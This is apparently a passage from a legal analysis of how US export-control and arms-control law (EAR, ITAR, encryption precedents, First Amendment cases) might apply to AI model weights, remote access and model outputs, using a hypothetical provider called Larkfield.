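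The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may have room to change its definition of an export. It states in part 734 of its regulations that the part shows how far it has exercised its legal authority, not the limits of that authority. BIS has already written a special definition for certain encryption software, under which making the software available for transfer abroad over the internet can be an export. A new regulation could treat remote access to models in a similar way, if the statute permits it. An is-informed letter is a weaker basis for controlling remote access, because the power to send one covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers as the regulations already define them.

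### Whether the answers are technology

Rozenshtein considers a theory that an individual answer might itself be technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use an item under the EAR, such as software for cyberattacks. This theory avoids the problem of release because the user plainly receives the answer. If Larkfield's model gave a customer in Singapore unpublished instructions for building controlled intrusion software, Larkfield would have sent those instructions out of the country, whatever the status of its weights.

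This theory fits the EAR better than the claim that every user receives the model, but it covers much less. Many answers, such as a translated invoice or a summary of shipping rules, have nothing to do with a controlled item. Others repeat published information, which is generally outside the EAR. Officials would have to identify the type of answer and the item it helped someone develop or use.

The June letter did neither. It also restricted access before the models had produced the answers in question, although BIS's own position is that potential access is not a release. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not stop dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could.

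The theory would also affect providers that have never received a letter. If some answers are controlled technology, a provider may already need a licence to send them to certain users. It cannot review each answer by hand, so filters would be part of its export compliance. Mayer Brown considers it possible that BIS was mainly concerned with offensive outputs and did not mean to claim jurisdiction over AI models in general. That version of the government's position is the easiest to defend, although the order was much broader.

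### Whether Commerce could require a worldwide licence

One power Commerce cited was section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use or diversion. The section covers military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and other countries, including Iran and North Korea. Officials review licence applications with a presumption of denial.

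A user counts as a military-intelligence end user if it belongs to an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a listed country's armed services. Military-intelligence end use is defined more narrowly and covers work on munitions-list items and certain other military items, or incorporation into them, in support of such an organisation. Asking a model to find flaws in a foreign bank's software does not obviously fit that definition, but the risk that the user would be a Chinese military-intelligence unit could be enough for the controls to apply.

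The government's best argument for a worldwide order is the risk of diversion. Remote users can hide where they are and who they work for, and Anthropic could not reliably establish their nationality. A ban limited to China and Russia might therefore have failed to keep out those countries' intelligence services. Mayer Brown agrees that the reported offensive capabilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding a risk, but it calls it unprecedented to use this section to impose a licence requirement on every foreign person, regardless of country or end use.

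Section 744.22 refers to "specific exports", which favours a narrower order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Commerce has regularly used is-informed letters to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular parties. Even if a court accepted that diversion can occur through any country, it could still ask why Commerce had to restrict users in every country, including foreign staff in Anthropic's own offices.

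The evidence needed to show an unacceptable risk is also unsettled. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts two tests. Officials could ask how much a model adds to what an adversary can already do, or they could act whenever a model has a sensitive capability. Anthropic's defence that other public models could find the same flaws matters under the first test but hardly at all under the second. The first test keeps controls rare, but officials need detailed knowledge of rival models to apply it. The second lets them act before a capability spreads and can no longer be recalled, but it could justify controls on nearly every frontier model. Commerce has not published a standard that establishes which test applies.

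The second power was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the provision on emerging and foundational technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The U.S. Code allows interim controls under this provision, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". That language supports using a letter, and an interim control would do little good if Commerce always had to finish a new regulation first.

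But the provision applies to technology that the government has identified through the interagency process in the same section, which must include notice and comment. The words about interim controls let Commerce postpone a regulation but do not clearly let it skip the identification. The government could point to its general 2018 request for comments on AI, but that came more than seven years before these models. Kessler's statement that no interagency review was necessary is a good answer for section 744.22, which does not require one, but a poor one for section 4817 unless the government had already identified the technology by the required process.

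### Informational materials and sanctions law

Commerce also may not use section 4817 to control technology described in 50 U.S.C. 1702(b), part of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main statute behind US economic sanctions. The Berman Amendment, in section 1702(b), bars controls on "informational materials", which could matter for AI. Harvard Law Review describes the amendment as a limit that the EAR lack. This is correct for section 744.22, but section 4817, one of the letter's two grounds, incorporates the limit by cross-reference.

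Legion argued in its complaint that Fable 5 and its outputs were informational materials. An essay or a diagram from a model looks much like one from a publisher, and a ban on sending it abroad raises similar concerns about free expression. However, the Treasury's sanctions rules exempt materials that already exist, whereas a model writes its answer on request. A court might also distinguish an essay from working attack code. The weights are even harder to describe as informational material, since their main use is to run a program.

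Sanctions would have solved one of Commerce's problems, because they can restrict services and financial dealings even when no technology is released. But the Berman Amendment would then apply directly to the whole order, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. Harvard Law Review also considers Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign threats to information technology. It finds the order a poor fit because it mainly concerns imports and requires agencies to determine which countries or persons are foreign adversaries. It would be difficult to justify a control on every foreigner with such a determination.

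### How the November 2026 rule reaches remote computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) avoided most of these questions in the rule it published on 19 November 2026. BIS regulates the chips that supply computing power to remote users, not the connection between user and server. Chips are physical goods, so shipping them to a foreign data centre is an export under any reading of the Export Administration Regulations.

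Under new section 744.24, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will serve a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS reviews applications case by case. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined computing power. Sites that share work over a network count together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing one customer's work between two linked buildings.

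The control continues after the chips arrive. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers, then rents most of them to a Chinese company a year later. The new rule requires a licence for this because a change of end use or end user within a foreign country is an in-country transfer, even if the chips don't move. The requirement applies even if the current owner took no part in the original export. Data centres that were already selling such access have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

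Eighteen months before the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which it described as an update to its earlier advisory opinions. It warned chip exporters and cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew that a model trained for a customer headquartered in China or another embargoed country would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. US persons who supported such training could need one too, even if they exported nothing. Under the November rule, where the customer is headquartered and the amount of computing power can trigger the licence requirement without knowledge of a military purpose.

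Whether section 744.24 applies to Larkfield depends on where its servers are. It does not apply to answers sent from Oregon, because those servers have not left the United States and an in-country transfer can occur only within a foreign country. If Larkfield ran its model in a Malaysian data centre and served Chinese companies at large scale, the data centre could be providing computing power "to or for" them. BIS cites both training and running advanced models as reasons for the rule. It is less clear how a provider should attribute the computing power behind a shared chat service to each customer, particularly when many small accounts add up to a large total.

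The rule therefore covers some remote use of models hosted abroad, but remote access alone does not trigger it. Its clearest target is a Chinese company that rents thousands of chips to train its own model. That company could still pay to query a model on US servers, unless another restriction applied to the company or its intended use of the model.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed the bill in January 2026, according to Rozenshtein, and it was still pending as of 30 June, according to Mayer Brown.

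Both sources treat the bill as a sign that existing law does not reach ordinary remote access. If BIS already had the power it asserted in June, the bill would be largely unnecessary. This supports the objection to the letter but cannot settle the matter. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and one chamber's view in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The advisory opinions and the definition of release are better evidence, because they show how BIS understood its rules before the dispute.

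The November rule is consistent with either view of the statute. BIS may have chosen to regulate chips because it doubted its power over access, or because chips are easier to count and inspect than accounts.

The bill would not by itself require a licence for every foreign user of an American model. It would allow remote access to an item to be controlled, but the model would still have to be an item subject to the EAR, and a rule or letter would have to impose a licence requirement. With ECCN 4E091 gone, Larkfield's closed weights have no entry of their own. Even if the bill became law, Larkfield could probably keep serving the shipping company without a licence until BIS listed the model or sent Larkfield a letter requiring one.

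## Whether a general-purpose model can be a defense article

Commerce treated the models as items outside the munitions list when it sent its June letter to Anthropic. If a model were found to be a defense article, Commerce's rules would no longer apply to it, and the provider would need the State Department's approval for almost every foreign customer, including those in allied countries.

### The ITAR definitions

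Title 22 of the Code of Federal Regulations contains the definitions in part 120, the munitions list in part 121, and the registration rules in part 122. The State Department reorganised part 120 in September 2022 (*International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, Federal Register, 2022), so older cases and guides cite different section numbers.

Section 120.31, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, defines a defense article as any item or technical data that the U.S. Munitions List designates. The section mentions "models", but the word refers to objects, such as mockups, that reveal technical data. None of the list's 21 categories is for AI, but some entries cover software by its function. The eCFR text of Category XVI includes tools that simulate the effects of nuclear detonations, and Category XIV includes Department of Defense-funded tools for designing chemical or biological weapons.

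The eCFR's *Technical data* (section 120.33) defines technical data as information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defense article, along with certain classified information and any software "directly related to defense articles". The ITAR's definition of software includes algorithms and logic flow, so model weights fit it more easily than the EAR's definition, which covers only programs. But weights must still be directly related to a defense article to count as technical data. The definition of technical data excludes general scientific principles taught in schools and universities.

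The ITAR's definition of technical data also excludes information in the public domain, which section 120.34 defines by a list of channels, such as bookshops, public libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States, university research that is ordinarily published, and public release with the approval of the responsible government agency. Unlike the EAR's exclusion for published material, the list does not mention public websites. It also refers only to "information", which the definition of technical data treats separately from software, so a provider could not be sure that the exclusion covers weights.

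The eCFR's *Defense service* (section 120.32) defines a defense service as helping a foreign person design, make, repair or use a defense article. The term also covers supplying technical data to a foreign person and giving foreign forces military training, including military advice.

Many entries on the list cover parts and software only if they are "specially designed", a term that section 120.41 defines in two steps. Under the eCFR's *Specially designed*, software meets the initial test if its development gave it the properties responsible for a controlled level of performance, or if it is for use in or with a defense article. The section then releases software that meets this test if the developer made it as general-purpose software with no particular product or type of product in mind, or knew it would be used with both listed and unlisted products. The developer must prove either claim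 with documents from the time of development, such as marketing plans or contracts.

### Commodity jurisdiction and Category XXI

A provider unsure whether its model is a defense article can file a commodity jurisdiction request. The State Department consults the Pentagon and Commerce, then considers the product's form, fit, function and performance, along with the history of its design and use. For software, form means its design, logic flow and algorithms, and fit means its ability to connect with a defense article. The eCFR's *General Policies and Processes* states that a company can apply without registering and appeal twice within the department. It also states that decisions under the Arms Export Control Act are exempt from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency in court.

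The eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services* lets the department designate an article that matches no entry if it offers "equivalent performance capabilities" to a listed one. If a general-purpose model could do the work of a listed weapons-design tool, the department could designate it even though nobody built it for that purpose.

The same policy requires control of any article that provides a "critical military or intelligence advantage such that it warrants control". Such an article goes into Category XXI until the department amends the appropriate category. The director of the Office of Defense Trade Controls Policy makes the decision, considering what the article can do and how other countries control it. The director can also extend control to parts specially designed for the article.

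Category XXI was once rarely used. *Recent ITAR Amendments Expand the U.S. Munitions List and Signal Further Expansion* (Stagg, 2025) traces several of that year's new entries to Category XXI decisions, including entries for greases, equipment for improvised explosive devices and large uncrewed submarines. Stagg expected the list to keep growing. Since then, however, the State Department has announced some removals under an April 2025 executive order to focus the list on the most sensitive technologies. In July 2026, it removed many firearm suppressors because they no longer gave a critical advantage (Federal Register, 2026). The law firm Thompson Hine reports a September proposal to remove more items.

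These changes do not settle the status of general-purpose models. In December 2025, *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) still called for State Department guidance on AI testing.

### Four models under the definitions

The table gives the likely result for four kinds of model. "Covered" means that the ITAR apply. The last column concerns help given to foreign persons.

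| | Model | Tuning data | Answers | Engineers' help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, except military training |
| Model tuned on classified or controlled data | Covered if classified, directly related to a defense article, or able to disclose the data | Covered | Covered if they disclose the data | Covered if it discloses the data or concerns a defense article |
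| Model built for a weapon | Covered | Covered if required for the weapon | Covered if they contain technical data | Covered |
| General model that gives a controlled answer | Probably not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered if it conveys technical data |

No entry describes Larkfield's main model, and selling it to a navy would not change that, because intended use after export is not by itself a factor in classification. The classification is less obvious if a contractor builds the model into a missile-defense system, since the model is then software for use with a defense article. Larkfield would have to show from its records that it had developed a general-purpose product. If it had been negotiating with the contractor during training, it could not say that it had no particular product in mind, but it could still show that it was also developing the model for civilian products.

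A provider needs to take more care over its engineers' work than over the model itself. Under the rule on military training, training can be a defense service even if it involves no defense article. Teaching a foreign army's officers to plan a campaign with an unlisted model could therefore be a defense service, though showing a foreign defense ministry's clerks how to write prompts probably would not be.

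### Tuning on classified or controlled data

The ministry's documents could change the result for the customised model. Category XVII covers articles that are classified for national security and are not listed elsewhere on the list. The ITAR definition of "classified" includes classification under another government's rules. If the tuned weights are classified under the ministry's rules, Larkfield would probably need a State Department licence to send them from California, even if the model only helps staff order spare parts. Larkfield's original model would remain outside the list.

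Unclassified data can also be technical data. If the ministry supplies repair manuals for a tank on the munitions list, the manuals are technical data even when the tank is foreign, because the ITAR's definition of a defense article includes foreign products. A model tuned to guide mechanics through those repairs is probably software directly related to the tank. The model's answers are technical data when they disclose controlled repair details, and helping foreign mechanics use those answers is a defense service.

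A model that was trained on the manuals but has some other purpose is harder to classify. According to Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, weights may be controlled if they "reflect controlled system characteristics or operational capabilities". This could cover too much, because training on a document changes the weights even when nobody can recover anything useful from them. A narrower reading would cover the weights if a user can extract the controlled details, since the weights then hold the information in another form. The regulations do not specify how much of the data must survive training.

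The ministry's plan to analyse intelligence raises a separate issue. One entry covers electronic systems specially designed for intelligence purposes that analyse information from the electromagnetic spectrum, and a State Department rule in the Federal Register (2026) preserves it until August 2028. A system that Larkfield tuned to interpret intercepted radio signals could fit that entry even if it contained no classified data, but one that summarises newspaper articles for the same analysts would not.

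### A model built for a weapon

A model that guides a missile or identifies targets for an armed drone is the clearest candidate for munitions control. It is software for use in a defense article, and a developer that built it for that weapon cannot claim it is general-purpose. Friling Law considers such software unlikely to be commercially separable from the weapon.

The training data may also be technical data if the weapon's development requires it. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that arms producers often collect and label their own data, which makes it easier to establish that a dataset or model is for a controlled item. Basic learning algorithms have so many other uses that they would usually not meet the corresponding test in international control lists, even if the finished model did.

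The weapon's outputs need separate treatment because a target's coordinates don't normally show how to build or repair the weapon, although a detailed log might show how it works. Larkfield's engineers provide a defense service if they advise a foreign manufacturer on connecting the model to the missile, even if they send no files.

Many military products will combine a general model with a small amount of weapon-specific training. The general model can keep its civilian status while the adapted version is a defense article. Larkfield would therefore do better to keep the general model and the adapted version as separate files than to merge the weapon training into the model it sells to everyone.

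### Controlled information in an answer

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports tests that the Law Reform Institute ran with an expert who had analysed commodity jurisdiction cases for the State Department. The institute asked models from four leading US developers direct questions about several categories of defense articles and did not try to defeat safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably qualify as technical data in at least one category.

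The institute did not build anything from the answers, so the tests do not establish how accurate they were. Accuracy matters legally because a design that does not work is hardly information "required" to make a weapon. Still, some controlled answers are likely to be correct, and models have improved.

A model's answer goes to one user and may combine public facts into a design that no one has published, so it does not enter the public domain just because anyone can open an account. The provider's strongest defense is that the particular information was already in a library or patent, but the provider cannot easily check this before the model replies.

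Just Security concludes that the company operating a closed model is probably the exporter, because it controls access and the user is the recipient. Civil liability is strict, so showing that a user had tricked the model would not be a complete defense. The company's liability as exporter does not make the whole model technical data. Otherwise, any model with enough engineering knowledge would be a defense article, and the requirement of a direct relationship would have little effect.

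A single answer could nevertheless change the provider's legal status. Supplying technical data to a foreign person is a defense service, and a business that provides a defense service even once must register. On a literal reading, Larkfield could have to register because its model gave a customer in Singapore a controlled missile design, even though Larkfield never intended to enter the arms trade.

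### What classification requires of the company

Larkfield would also have to register as a manufacturer if it made a weapon model solely for the Department of War. It would still need approval before sending the model abroad or helping a foreign customer use it. The State Department can refuse or revoke a licence whenever it considers that advisable for national security or foreign policy. Under its Blue Lantern programme, it can also check how foreign recipients use defense articles.

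Foreign staff need approval too, and the ITAR treat their nationality more strictly than the EAR do. Under the ITAR, releasing technical data to a foreign employee counts as an export to every country where that person has ever been a citizen or is now a permanent resident. Releasing data to a Canadian engineer on a US work visa who was once a Chinese citizen would therefore count as an export to both Canada and China, and China is under a US arms embargo. According to Export Compliance Daily, the aerospace manufacturer Precision Castparts was fined $3 million after the State Department said a subsidiary had illegally shared technical data with foreign employees.

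These rules can obstruct safety testing. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that many leading biosecurity experts are foreign nationals, and that a licence can take a month or more, while developers want to finish testing within weeks. The ITAR exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia do not cover controlled information about biological agents. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general authorisations to test models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that liability for controlled answers gives developers a reason to test before release. An exemption for approved testers would preserve that incentive without delaying the tests.

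Classification can also affect products that contain the model. Under section 120.11(c), a defense article stays under the ITAR after someone builds it into an unlisted product, unless a rule provides otherwise. Nobody can export the larger product with the controlled part inside unless the ITAR permit it, although the product itself does not become a weapon. A company may be unable to remove controlled training from a merged file of weights the way it could remove a controlled radio from a civilian aircraft, and the entire file would then need a licence.

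The department sometimes writes exceptions to this rule, such as one for certain civil aircraft with protective military equipment (KPMG, 2026). To write a comparable exception for models, it would have to define when the controlled training is a minor enough part of the product, which is difficult to measure in a model's weights.

### The Defense Distributed cases

The State Department has applied these rules to files that anyone could download. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), Defense Distributed posted files in 2012 that let people with 3D printers make working plastic guns or gun parts. The department wrote in May 2013 that the company might have exported technical data without permission. Defense Distributed took the files down and filed a commodity jurisdiction request,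 and the department decided that the ITAR covered only some of them.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015 but failed to obtain a preliminary injunction, and an appeals court upheld the denial. The parties settled in June 2018, and the following month the department approved the files for public release and temporarily excluded them from the munitions list. The settlement ended the case without a final judgment on whether the department could stop the company from publishing the files.

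The files later changed regimes because, in January 2020, the State and Commerce Departments issued rules that moved many firearms and their technical data to the Commerce Control List. A court in Washington State blocked the State Department's rule, but an appeals court reversed that decision in May 2021. The Texas court then dismissed Defense Distributed's remaining claims in 2023, largely because the State Department no longer regulated the files in dispute. The court declined to consider files for fully automatic guns, partly because the company had never requested a commodity jurisdiction determination for them.

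Posting controlled weights online might not free them from the ITAR, since the State Department treated posting 3D-printable gun files as a possible export. But those files were much more closely connected to a listed article than most weights are. A printer could turn them directly into a firearm, whereas a general-purpose model is not directly related to any single product. Unless the State Department lists the model itself, the precedent therefore best supports controlling weights tuned to design or operate a particular weapon.

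### The case for munitions treatment, and the objections

The strongest argument for listing the most dangerous general models is that the ITAR would close two gaps in the EAR. The EAR generally do not cover weights that a provider publishes without restrictions, and they probably do not treat remote access as an export. If a model were a defense article, the State Department could treat posting its weights as an export that needs approval. It could also argue that a provider hosting the model for a foreign customer is helping that customer use a defense article, which would make the hosting a defense service. The ITAR expressly define performing a defense service for a foreign person as an export.

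This matters most for a model that could carry out major cyberattacks or give expert help with a biological weapon. Such a model could offer a greater military advantage than many items already on the list, and the policy on Category XXI does not exempt an article because it also has civilian uses. The department could act before writing a permanent entry. Waiting for a developer to build the model into a weapon would be a poor safeguard if users could get the dangerous help from it directly.

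The main objection is that a listing would apply to the whole model, even though the model may perform one dangerous task and thousands of ordinary ones. A Canadian school would need authorisation to use it for lesson plans. SIPRI warns that controls on all widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. Foreign companies would also have a reason to avoid US models, because any product containing one could require US government permission.

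The State Department could reduce this burden with exemptions. Stagg describes one the department wrote for some of the large uncrewed submarines added in 2025, covering activities such as scientific research and the search for natural resources. An exemption for civilian users of a model would be harder to run. The provider would have to register before relying on it and, for each export, record the user's name and address, the stated purpose and the date. These requirements are practical for a few submarines, or for a model available to a hundred vetted laboratories, but not for a public chat service with millions of users.

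Another objection is that if an open model can match a closed one within months, the closed model may lose its critical advantage soon after the department lists it. The department can remove items, but the dispute over the gun files lasted eight years. The director must also consider other countries' controls before using Category XXI, and SIPRI finds no international agreement on which military uses of AI warrant especially strict export controls. A unilateral US listing could still be useful until a comparable foreign model appeared, but its value would then fall quickly.

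Defense article status makes most sense for models built for weapons, versions that contain classified or controlled data, and perhaps an exceptionally capable general-purpose model that its developer has not released to the public. For a model already on general sale, the State Department would have to show that the military advantage is large enough to justify licensing its ordinary uses too. Controlling only the dangerous version or service would be easier, if the provider can separate it from the rest.

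## Encryption: from the munitions list to commercial control

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments and armies long dominated the field, but by the 1990s banks, online shops and private citizens needed it too. US law treated most encryption software as a munition until 1996, when President Clinton transferred commercial encryption products to the Commerce Department's control. The Commerce rules are a possible template for lighter control of AI models, and lawsuits over the munitions rules gave rise to the argument that publishing model weights is a form of speech.

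### From munition to dual-use item

Category XIII of the munitions list covered cryptographic software, so a company needed State Department approval to export even a commercial product. A State Department official warned that the spread of such products would help foreign intelligence targets hide information from the US government, according to the Ninth Circuit's ruling on the controls in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999).

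*Executive Order 13026* (Clinton, 1996) set the conditions for moving encryption products to the Commerce list. Clinton determined that exporting them could harm national security even if foreign companies sold comparable products. Commerce could consider foreign availability but did not have to grant a licence or lift a control because of it. The order also gave the Justice Department a vote on the boards that review licence applications. In a memorandum issued the same day, Clinton warned that the products would return to the munitions list if Commerce could not maintain adequate controls under a new export statute.

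Commerce took over encryption export controls with an interim rule on 30 December 1996 (Federal Register, 1996). Exporters gained little at first because they still generally needed a licence for every country except Canada, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Posting encryption software on the internet also counted as an export unless the publisher took steps to keep foreigners from accessing it, though printed code was exempt.

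In January 2000, a rule released mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits from the special encryption controls, once officials had reviewed them (Federal Register, 2000). Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 64-bit key has about 17 million times as many possibilities as a 40-bit one. The rule also eased controls on open-source code. In 2002, BIS allowed companies to export mass-market products with longer keys to most destinations without a licence after a 30-day review.

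Later changes reduced the paperwork. Crowell & Moring's *welcome revisions to the encryption export control regulations* describes a rule that lifted encryption controls on products whose main function is not computing, communications, data storage, networking or information security. The law firm reported that another change in the same rule would cut licence applications for encryption technology by about 60%. According to GW Thompson Law, another revision ended a registration requirement for companies that classify their own products.

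### How the rules work now

Suppose Larkfield also writes an encrypted messaging app. If it publishes the source code, BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* takes that code outside the EAR, even if Larkfield charges companies that build commercial products with it. Until 2021, Larkfield would have had to email BIS and the National Security Agency (NSA) the code's web address. BIS's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021), a rule issued that March, kept this requirement only for "non-standard cryptography", which broadly means proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has approved. BIS expected the change to reduce the number of notices by 80%.

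The BIS guidance page *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* still describes the older notice requirement for all public source code, but the regulation takes precedence. The page also explains that a product does not become publicly available merely because it uses open-source encryption. Larkfield must therefore assess a closed app as a whole, even if every encryption routine in it came from a public library.

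If the app is closed and uses encryption to keep data confidential, it starts under ECCN 5D002, the entry for encryption software. The parallel entries are 5A002 for hardware and 5E002 for technology. All three require a licence for every destination except Canada unless an exception applies.

The mass-market rule covers products that are sold widely to the public and have encryption the user cannot easily change. Once Larkfield or BIS has classified the app as mass-market, it falls under ECCN 5D992 and is no longer subject to the special encryption and national security controls. If Larkfield then offers it as a free download, the EAR no longer applies to it.

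Most other encryption products can use License Exception ENC, which replaces individual licences with conditions that depend on the product and customer. The main requirements in BIS's *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* are:

| Product | Before export | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-market app with standard encryption | The company classifies it | No routine report |
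| Ordinary business software with standard encryption | The company classifies it | One report, due the following February |
| Product with non-standard encryption | Classification request and 30-day wait | No routine sales report |
| High-capacity network equipment, penetration tool, or product customised for a government | Classification request, usually a 30-day wait, and limits on customers | Sales reports twice a year |

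A classification request includes answers to a technical questionnaire. If BIS raises no objection within 30 days, the company may export, although BIS can pause this period while it seeks more information. Companies can usually ship to customers in a group of favoured countries as soon as they file. If Larkfield adapted the app for the defense ministry, it would have to file a request, but it would not have to wait if the ministry's country belonged to that group.

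The exception does not cover countries such as Cuba and North Korea. A company also cannot use it for penetration tools or certain network-analysis tools if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use them against a system without the owner's permission.

In 2021, BIS estimated that removing mass-market products with standard encryption from self-classification reports would cut the reports by 60%. Three quarters of submissions concerned only mass-market products, and about 80% of the products in those submissions used standard encryption (0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6).

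### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

In 1994, the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that contains source code. The department found that the book was in the public domain. Karn then asked about a disk of encryption source code. In its final decision, the State Department (1995) held that the disk was a defense article.

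Karn sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia and lost in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Judge Charles Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the source code. He upheld the restriction because the government was regulating the spread of encryption abroad, not the ideas in the code. An appeals court sent the case back to the district court in 1997, after the Commerce Department had taken over the controls.

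Daniel Bernstein had more success with his claim. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a paper, in source code and in English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three, and dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued in 1995. Bernstein meant Snuffle partly as a protest. The rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which convert an input into an output of fixed size, and Snuffle turned a hash function into an encryption system. The source code he submitted left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself.

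District Judge Marilyn Patel ruled for Bernstein in 1996 and 1997, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed by two votes to one in May 1999. The majority held that encryption source code was expressive because cryptographers use it to explain their methods to one another, much as economists use graphs. The majority therefore considered the licensing scheme a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. It objected that the scheme applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials almost unlimited discretion, and lacked safeguards such as a firm deadline and judicial review.

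The government argued that it was regulating the code's function rather than its expression. The majority replied that a functional use does not remove constitutional protection, but emphasised that its ruling was narrow. It expressed no view on object code and added that much software is surely not expressive. In dissent, Judge T. G. Nelson argued that most people want encryption code as a tool and have no interest in discussing it. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules as they applied to his own work, but would not have struck them down for everyone. Judge Bright joined the majority but saw merit in Nelson's view and suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case.

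Less than five months after the ruling, the full Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, order of 30 September 1999). The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and the court returned the case to Judge Patel. She ruled against Bernstein in 2003 because he no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

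Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs fell under ECCN 5D002. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but would need one for an electronic version containing the restricted software. A district court ruled that source code's function outweighed its expressive value.

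The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in 2000 and held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The court said judges should consider the code's function later, when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that the rule would directly reduce them. National security could outweigh Junger's interest, but the record did not settle whether it did, so the court sent the case back for reconsideration under the amended rules.

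None of the three cases produced a national rule. *Junger*, the only appellate ruling of its kind that still stands, held that the First Amendment protects source code but did not decide whether the export controls were valid. It binds only federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. The Supreme Court never took up the question. In all three cases, the government changed its rules while the litigation was pending. Similarly, Commerce's withdrawal of the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models ended Legion's suit.

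### Whether model weights are protected expression

A provider could use these cases to challenge a licence requirement for publishing weights, but a court would first have to accept that source code is speech. The Sixth Circuit has settled that point, and its ruling is persuasive authority elsewhere. The Ninth Circuit explained the point more fully, but its opinion is no longer binding.

The provider would then have to show that weights deserve the same treatment, the point on which scholars disagree most. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein 2024) argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly instruct machines. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher 2025) likewise considers a model's algorithms probably protected but its weights probably not. Nobody can read a trillion numbers as a programmer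 reads source code, so weights are closer in this respect to object code, whose protection the Ninth Circuit expressly left undecided.

On the other side, the Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. The digital rights group CDT (2024) says more cautiously that the government may need to tailor its rules to satisfy the amendment.

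The *Bernstein* majority relied on evidence of how cryptographers communicated, so a court might want similar evidence about AI researchers. Some researchers study weights directly to learn how a model works, or publish altered weights so that others can test a finding. Such evidence would support protection for their releases, but would be less helpful to a company that publishes weights mainly so that customers can run the model. Nelson's objection is also stronger for weights, since most people who download them want to use them.

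In *AI + 1A*, Bartholdi (2026) bases the case for protection on a model's outputs. He argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and that developers make editorial choices when they select training data and design safeguards. This argument avoids the problem that weights are unreadable, and it extends to closed services. But officials who restrict a model because it can attack computer networks are not objecting to its developer's editorial choices. Americans' right to receive ideas is also a weak ground for challenging a rule that blocks only foreign users.

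Even if weights are speech, the provider must show that the licence requirement is a prior restraint. Mark and Scher think restrictions on open release or remote access would be prior restraints, which is compatible with their doubts about weights if the restrictions also cover code or model outputs. The *Bernstein* majority's objections would apply strongly to the June 2026 order, which gave no criteria for restoring access. A rule with published criteria, a 30-day deadline and prompt court review would be easier to defend.

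The government could still win by proving a serious danger. Tests showing that a model can help make a biological weapon would be stronger evidence than a general concern about intercepting messages. But if an open model with the same ability were already available, the government would struggle to show that its restriction reduced the harm.

Whether officials label model weights "software" or "technology" could affect a legal challenge to the controls. In 1996, Clinton directed that encryption software should not count as "technology", because the government was controlling its function and not its informational value. BIS did the opposite in 2025, listing model weights as technology, which the EAR define as information. A provider could cite that label as evidence that the government was restricting information. If weights return to the control list, listing them as software would better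 fit the argument that the government is controlling their function.

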